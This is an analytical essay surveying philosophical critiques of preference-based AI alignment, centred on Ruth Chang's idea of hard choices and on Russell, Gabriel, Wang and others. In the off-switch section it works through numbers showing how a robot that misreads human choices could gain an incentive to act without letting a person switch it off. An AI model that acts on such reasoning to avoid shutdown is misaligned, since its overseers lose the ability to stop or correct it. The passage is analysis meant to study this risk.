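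Russell speaks of preferences because the word "values" is ambiguous. An earlier version of his principles, quoted by Goodman, referred to human "values". Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* reprints a passage from Russell's book explaining that in ordinary speech values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas, whereas in his field the word means something close to utility, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise". Russell intends the technical sense. He does not want to install a moral code in machines, and suggests that they could learn a separate model of each person's preferences. He adds that machines could get most moral dilemmas wrong without causing a catastrophe.

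### Two objections to learning preferences

Chang also objects to Russell's first principle on grounds that do not involve parity. In her unpublished draft she imagines Adam, a narcissist who always prefers to put himself first. Even if we corrected his logic and his factual errors, he might still have the same preferences. A machine that satisfied them would not be aligned with human values. If designers instead count only preferences that respond properly to values, then those values determine which preferences count, and the machine needs information about them.

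Russell acknowledges part of this problem by listing the preferences of evil people among the open questions for his approach. He also told Gardels that, "every time", one person's right to life outweighs another's religious belief in killing. Summing preferences might usually give that result, because the victim strongly prefers to live. But when Russell says "every time", he is appealing to a value, which supports Chang's point.

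The second objection is that some preferences do not exist until a person commits. If a graduate is choosing between law and philosophy and the reasons for each are on a par, there is no hidden preference for a machine to discover. Goodman concludes that people do not have "anything like a reward function", and that observing their behaviour cannot reveal the reasons they create for themselves. He also cites psychological research in which people rank options differently when asked to choose between them than when asked to price them. This suggests that people often construct preferences as they answer, though someone who believes preferences are complete could treat the differences as errors.

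Russell's framework can include people who do not know their own preferences, and he considers it an important open question how machines should treat preferences that change with experience. Neither case covers a preference that does not yet exist. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the same distinction without relying on Chang, separating uncertainty about which utility function a person has from uncertainty about whether the person has one. Assistance games represent only the first kind of uncertainty.

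Russell could answer that preferences over complete futures already take commitments into account. In one future the graduate commits to law and becomes a lawyer, and in another she commits to philosophy and becomes a philosopher. This doesn't solve the problem, since those two futures may themselves be on a par.

Goodman's claim about hidden reasons is easier to answer. Two graduates who enter law may look alike even if one has committed and the other has drifted, but Russell counts what people say as evidence, so a graduate could tell the machine which she had done. The hiring committee in Chang's own example reports its commitment this way.

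### Asking when there is nothing to learn

Russell's machine already does much of what Chang wants, because it has a reason to consult people when it is unsure, but it consults them to learn something. Russell notes that if a machine cannot get more evidence about an objective, it can average over the remaining possibilities and act on the result. In a hard choice, no further evidence would show which option is better. A machine that treats the choice as a case of uncertainty will therefore either keep looking for an answer that does not exist or take the average and act. Chang wants it to stop and let a person decide, even when it has nothing left to learn.

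The difference matters for Russell's best-known safety argument, which he developed with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0. The human knows how much the action is worth to them, but the robot does not.

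Suppose the robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human will allow the action when it is worth +10 and switch the robot off when it is worth −6. Waiting is therefore worth 5 on average, so the robot does best by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a rational human, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

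The argument works only if the human's decision carries information about the action's value. If the human decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 1, half as much as acting, and the robot should act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch.

### The off switch when options are on a par

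If letting the robot act and switching it off are on a par, the action has no position on the theorem's scale, so the theorem does not apply. Whether the robot waits then depends on how it interprets the human's choices.

The dessert figures show how this could go wrong. Let sorbet stand for switching the robot off, plain pie for its plan, and pie with cream for a slightly improved plan. The human allows each plan half the time and prefers the improved plan to the original 90% of the time. A robot that fits the Bradley-Terry model to a large number of these choices will mistake the hard choice between the improved plan and switching off for an easy one that the human often gets wrong. It will become confident that the improved plan is worth 0.58 and that the human will mistakenly stop it 36% of the time. Waiting is then worth 64% of 0.58, or about 0.37, so the robot has an incentive to act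 without waiting.

If the human's choices really vary with mood, a better model solves the problem. The human knows today's mood, so waiting gives the robot useful information. If the options are on a par, a robot with a better model would not treat the human's answer as evidence of which option is better, so it would need another reason to wait. That reason might be that the decision belongs to the human or, if Chang is right about commitment, that the human can make one option better by committing to it. These may be good reasons, but they do not follow from Russell's argument, so designers would have to build them in.

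Russell's argument still works in the cases that worry him most. An incomplete ranking can still contain clear verdicts, and a plan that would kill people is not on a par with switching the robot off. Suppose we score every action on two scales, with switching off at 0 on both, and a robot estimates that its plan is equally likely to score +10 and +8 or −6 and −4. Acting at once has an expected score of 2 on each scale. Waiting for a human who would stop the plan only if it is bad has expected scores of 5 and 4. Waiting is best on both scales, so the robot has a reason not to disable its off switch, even without a single scale.

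Russell does not appear to have published a reply to Chang or Goodman. Chang writes in a note to her draft that assistance games could be recast in terms of values, but that she has not yet convinced Russell that this is needed. His closest public answer is to Gardels, who had argued that people's values are too diverse for a single standard. Russell replied that a machine could maximise the sum of everyone's utilities, so that its choices would reflect the different values of the people they affect. That addresses disagreement between people, but if one person's own ranking has gaps, no single number represents that person's preferences, and the machine has no definite utility for that person to include in the sum.

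## Gabriel's principles, systems with several objectives, and language models

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, would handle disagreement between people by looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept as fair, whereas Russell would add up their preferences. Chang's critique applies less directly to Gabriel's theory, because a set of principles does not have to place every option on a single scale.

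### What should AI be aligned with?

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six possible targets for alignment:

| Target | What the machine does | Gabriel's main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | It may take me too literally |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may intend something harmful or foolish |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour suggests I prefer | I may choose badly |
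| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | I might still want to harm myself or others |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | My interests may conflict with other people's claims |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society sees it | People disagree about values |

Gabriel gives several reasons not to rely on revealed preferences. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and everyday choices are a poor guide to rare situations such as emergencies. Some people want things that harm them, or want to control how others live. Drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, he adds that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want less than they deserve.

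Gabriel therefore favours aligning AI with values, which in practice means people's beliefs about value. Principles based on these beliefs can combine the other targets. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, would let a machine follow a person's wishes unless doing so harmed someone else.

That leaves the problem of whose values to use. Gabriel thinks that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and reason. Building the theory into powerful machines would impose it on people who reasonably reject it. The political philosopher John Rawls held that people can agree on principles for one part of life while disagreeing about morality as a whole. Gabriel applies this idea to AI and considers three ways to find such principles:

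- People may already agree on some principles, though for different reasons. Human rights have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. However, the most widely accepted rights only forbid certain acts and don't help a designer decide which goals to pursue.
- People could ask what they would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects them to choose safety. They might also want opportunities for human control, and might insist that AI benefit the worst-off.
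- A society could combine individual views, either by adding up preferences or by discussion and voting. Gabriel sees serious obstacles to adding up preferences, including proofs by Kenneth Arrow and others that no rule for combining rankings meets a few mild conditions. Voting runs into some of the same problems, but it can make the chosen principles legitimate.

None of this requires trichotomy, because a right can rule out some options and leave the rest unranked. Gabriel also warns that the way engineers build machines may limit the values they can put into them. Reinforcement learning fits utilitarianism, which maximises a total, better than it fits rights, which forbid some acts even when the total benefit would be large. He and Chang agree on this, although he does not discuss parity in his article.

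Gabriel and Chang disagree more about gaps. Gabriel hopes for comprehensive principles, "leaving few gaps in coverage", but on Chang's theory, a set of principles would be wrong if it ranked every pair of options as better, worse or equal. The two views are compatible if the principles include a rule about who decides when the principles provide no ranking.

### Do principles need values?

In a note to her unpublished draft, Chang objects to using principles as the measure of alignment, and cites Gabriel's article as an example. Applying a principle such as "people should keep their promises" raises questions about values. We have to know whether it still holds when keeping a promise would lead to someone's death, and how to weigh the promise against the good that breaking it would do. Chang accepts that AI governance needs principles, but thinks they are too general to rule out more than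 the most extreme misalignment.

Chang is right that principles need interpretation. Gabriel makes a similar point about codes of AI ethics. He cites an analysis of 84 documents that found that they converge on principles such as fairness and transparency but differ over what these mean. He wants principles that are concrete enough to provide detailed guidance.

But the objection does not refute Gabriel's theory, because Chang asks what makes a machine's judgments correct, while Gabriel asks which principles people may fairly build into machines that affect others who disagree. Even if there is a correct answer about when a promise lapses, people will disagree about it and will need a fair way to choose the rule that machines follow. Chang faces this problem too, because she defines alignment as agreement with our best-considered judgments and so has to explain whose judgments count when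 people disagree.

Her objection is stronger against particular agreements. If everyone endorses "fairness", but half mean equal treatment and half mean equal outcomes, they have agreed only on a word, and whoever interprets it for the machine decides which meaning it uses. Gabriel's approach can deal with this only if the fair procedure also covers interpretation, as a legal system does with courts and appeals.

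### Who decides?

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, apply Chang's idea of parity to groups. Chang developed it for a single person or authority weighing options, but Dobbe and colleagues consider developers, users and everyone else a system affects, who have different interests and unequal power. They therefore see hard choices in design as political. They expect such choices at every stage, from deciding what a system is for to deciding whether people can complain about it or stop using it. They want developers to give people ways to object throughout, and to keep open the option of not building the system.

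Dobbe and colleagues also trace these choices to vagueness, for instance about what counts as "safe". Chang thinks a coin toss can settle a vague case. She replies in her draft that if the choices arose from vagueness, it would be unclear why a democratic decision should have any special legitimacy. She suggests that Dobbe and colleagues really mean parity.

This reply is not convincing, because people can have a right to a say no matter how the options compare. If a town votes on the name of a new bridge, for example, the result has authority even though the town could have drawn lots instead.

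A different problem for Dobbe and colleagues is that disagreement between people is not parity. Suppose all the drivers in a town prefer a new road to a park, and all the residents prefer the park. Nobody finds the choice hard, but the town still needs a fair way to decide, and Gabriel's theory is more useful for that than Chang's.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose replacing preferences with norms for social roles as the target of alignment. They argue that an AI assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant instead of maximising how well it satisfies its user's preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. Systems with different roles would have different standards, much as Chang wants separate small models for separate kinds of choice.

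Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also discuss incomplete rankings. Their example is someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They recommend representing such preferences with several scores, or with ranges instead of exact numbers, so that a system can make hard choices explicit.

Wang objects that norms for roles can also produce hard choices. A good assistant should be both honest and kind, for example, and these sometimes conflict. This is a reason not to expect norms to eliminate hard choices, but not a reason to go back to preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute incomplete preferences to the variety of human values and discuss the limits of human reasoning separately, so Wang is wrong to say that they treat incomplete preferences as a form of "bounded rationality".

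### Why a list of trade-offs does not detect hard choices

Wang writes mainly about AI agents with several objectives. He argues that current agents cannot identify hard choices and could not resolve them even if they did. He calls a choice hard whenever neither option is better and the two are not equal, whether or not parity is the reason. He calls such options "incommensurable".

Engineers have two basic methods for handling several objectives. One is the weighted total that Chang criticises, which cannot represent hard choices. Self-driving cars usually choose a path this way, with weights for factors such as safety, comfort and energy use.

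The other method is to list every option that no alternative dominates. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Engineers call this list the Pareto front. Wang's example is a 2020 study of liver transplants in the United States, in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating organs. They compared the policies on total deaths, regional differences in access and the distance organs travelled. They then ruled out the dominated policies and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

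It is tempting to treat the options on the list as hard choices, but Wang gives two reasons why this doesn't work:

- One undominated option can be clearly better than another. If an agent's objectives are preventing atrocities and enjoying dessert, then preventing the Holocaust does not dominate eating a piece of cake.
- Undominated options can be equally good. A shopper might be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Neither basket dominates the other, and the same would be true if the shopper found the choice hard.

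The list therefore shows that objectives conflict, but not whether the conflict makes the choice hard.

### Blockage, untrustworthiness and unreliability

Wang thinks that failing to identify hard choices causes three alignment problems, one of which he calls "blockage". Suppose ethicists all agree, with complete certainty, that no exact weighting of efficiency against fairness is correct. A method that needs an exact weighting cannot represent their view. Wang says this affects every moral theory that recognises several values, apart from a few that put them in a strict order. The problem is close to Chang's complaint about trade-offs, and the reply to that complaint also applies here, since a machine that misrepresents a hard choice can still choose acceptably.

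Another problem is untrustworthiness. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang thinks we would distrust a student who found this choice easy, and may distrust machines for the same reason. This is the weakest of the three problems, because it depends on how people feel about machines. Wang himself notes that people have long been happy to use ordinary software that cannot recognise hard choices.

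The unreliability problem concerns learning from people's choices. Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it after further thought, and the recorded choice is the same in each case. This is the most serious problem for current methods, which rely heavily on records of choices.

### A panel of reward models

Wang suggests that an agent could identify hard choices with a panel of reward models, each giving the objectives slightly different weights. If the models rank two options differently, the choice is hard. This extends the earlier idea of scoring each job applicant twice. Wang builds on work by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person torn between options to a jury whose members each hold a different permissible ranking.

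Suppose option A scores 10 on one value and 4 on another, while option B scores 4 and 10. The first model gives the two values weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the second model reverses them.

| Option | Scores on the two values | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 4 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| A+, slightly improved | 10.5 and 4 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| A++, greatly improved | 14 and 4 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
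| B | 4 and 10 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

Both models rank A+ above A, but their rankings of A+ and B differ, just as their rankings of A and B do. The small improvement leaves the choice hard, as it did with the desserts. Both models rank A++ above B, so that choice is easy. The panel can therefore separate the easy choice from the hard ones, which the Pareto front cannot do because A++ does not dominate B.

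The results depend heavily on the range of weights. If the weights were 0.49 and 0.51, the models would still rank A and B differently, but both would rank A+ above B. Designers who cannot justify one exact weighting would have to justify an exact range instead. The range also creates a sharp boundary. With the original weights, the choice stops being hard as soon as A's first score passes 13. Real choices between careers or cities probably don't have such precise limits.

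The panel represents an incomplete ranking, but it does not show that parity explains the incompleteness. Someone who thinks that one weighting is correct, but doesn't know which, could use the same panel to represent uncertainty. Someone who thinks "better" is vague could treat each weighting as one way of making it precise. Wang says that his panel differs from standard methods for handling uncertainty because no weighting on it is uniquely correct. This changes what the numbers mean without changing the numbers themselves, and it affects whether the agent should look for more evidence.

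Wang presents the panel as a concept and does not test it. He expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

### Could an AI resolve a hard choice?

For Wang, resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, not just picking one. He says no known AI can revise its objectives as freely as people do. Some systems can modify their own rewards, but only within a framework people designed.

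An agent that identifies a hard choice could ask a person, pick at random or, if engineers found a way, resolve the choice itself. Asking is often too slow for driving or financial trading. Wang sees nothing wrong with picking at random between Lisbon and Barcelona, but thinks it inappropriate for some weightier choices. An AI that could resolve hard choices would help in those cases. It might also be easier to hold accountable than one that picks at random, although Wang notes that most philosophers doubt we can hold AI accountable at all. But an AI that changes its own objectives could become dangerous and harder to understand, and people may want to make some value trade-offs themselves. Wang does not take a side.

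### Wang's criticisms of Chang

Wang agrees with Chang that AI design overlooks hard choices, but he has several criticisms of her 2024 chapter. He says she offers no constructive proposal, yet he quotes her view that a machine should stop and wait for human input, which seems to be one. He also says she does not explain why machines must recognise hard choices when we never asked this of older software. Her later analogy with well-meaning parents is a partial answer, since it explains what people lose when something else settles their hard choices.

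Another criticism is that Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons for action, while no AI responds to reasons. But a machine might detect that two options are on a par without responding to reasons itself, just as a thermometer measures heat without feeling it.

Wang's best criticism is that Chang does not specify which kind of AI she means and, in particular, does not discuss advanced language models. If someone asks these models about a difficult decision, they can readily say that the choice is hard and explain why.

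### Language models and value conflicts

Wang doesn't think this ability solves the problem. In his view, a language model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona is predicting what a decision-maker might say, not choosing between them. The distinction makes sense when the model only gives advice, but it matters less when the model acts as an agent. Once the model has booked the flight to Lisbon, it has settled the traveller's choice, whether it chose Lisbon or only predicted that someone would.

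He also argues that training on a single reward cannot help with hard choices, because developers settle the trade-offs when they combine several aims into that reward. This doesn't follow, for the same reason that Goodman's "hard limit" is too broad. A reward can score a model's answers without ranking the options those answers discuss, so developers can reward a model for calling a choice hard. Chang's claim that current design makes no room for hard choices is therefore too strong for language models, although the single scale still distorts comparisons between answers that are on a par, as a blunt reply and a gentle one can be.

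Wang reviews recent research and finds no study showing that these models identify hard choices reliably. Studies that treat language models as economic decision-makers assume that the model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Studies of moral dilemmas usually examine which option the model ends up favouring. Buyl and colleagues (2025) look at cases in which a model's principles conflict, so that someone has to use discretion. But Wang points out that a conflict between principles, like a place on the Pareto front, does not show that a choice is hard. "Maximise apples" and "maximise oranges" conflict over the two fruit baskets even if the shopper is indifferent. Researchers also cannot rely on how evenly a model spreads its probabilities between two answers, because uncertainty or equality could produce an even split too.

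Wang accepts that developers could in theory train a model on examples of hard choices that people have labelled. He doubts that this would work in practice, because few people can distinguish a hard choice from uncertainty or indifference, and a small group of experts would not represent everyone. But people can provide evidence of a hard choice without knowing the concept. Researchers could ask whether A, B or neither is better, then repeat the question after a small improvement to A and again after a large one. The answers "neither", "neither" and "A" would show the pattern of a hard choice that becomes easy after the large improvement.

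The same questions could test a language model. If it calls the original choice hard but picks A after a trivial improvement to A, it may be treating the options as equal. If it still calls the choice hard after an enormous improvement, it may just be cautious. The test would show whether the model uses the word "hard" consistently, but not why a ranking is incomplete.

### Training from written principles

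Developers also use written principles to train language models. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model judges answers against a list of principles, and developers use those judgments in training. Such a list can include two principles without ranking them, so writing one does not require assuming trichotomy, even if developers then turn the list into a single reward.

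In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that text alone is not a reliable guide. Gabriel and Goodman are among the co-authors, and Chang gave feedback on a draft. In one example, an AI has been told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing might help the student learn, and explaining the ideas might do some of both. The word "helpful" does not determine which response the AI should choose. Edelman and colleagues warn that a model may interpret such words inconsistently, and that adding more rules can create new conflicts.

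This is a practical version of Chang's objection that principles need values, and Gabriel has now endorsed it. But the argument rests on examples, and Edelman and colleagues do not measure how often trained models fail in these ways.

They recommend "thick" models of value, which represent why people care about something and how it relates to their other values. One method, Moral Graph Elicitation, draws partly on Chang's philosophy. A language model interviews people about a question such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone who first wants ChatGPT to quote the Bible against abortion may, on reflection, care about whether the girl can talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation, and researchers combine these judgments into a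 graph.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its results were fair, even if their own value did not win. This supports Gabriel's hope that people who disagree about morality can endorse a common procedure, but it is not evidence about hard choices. A graph can leave two values unranked, but developers who use it only to find the winning values lose that information.
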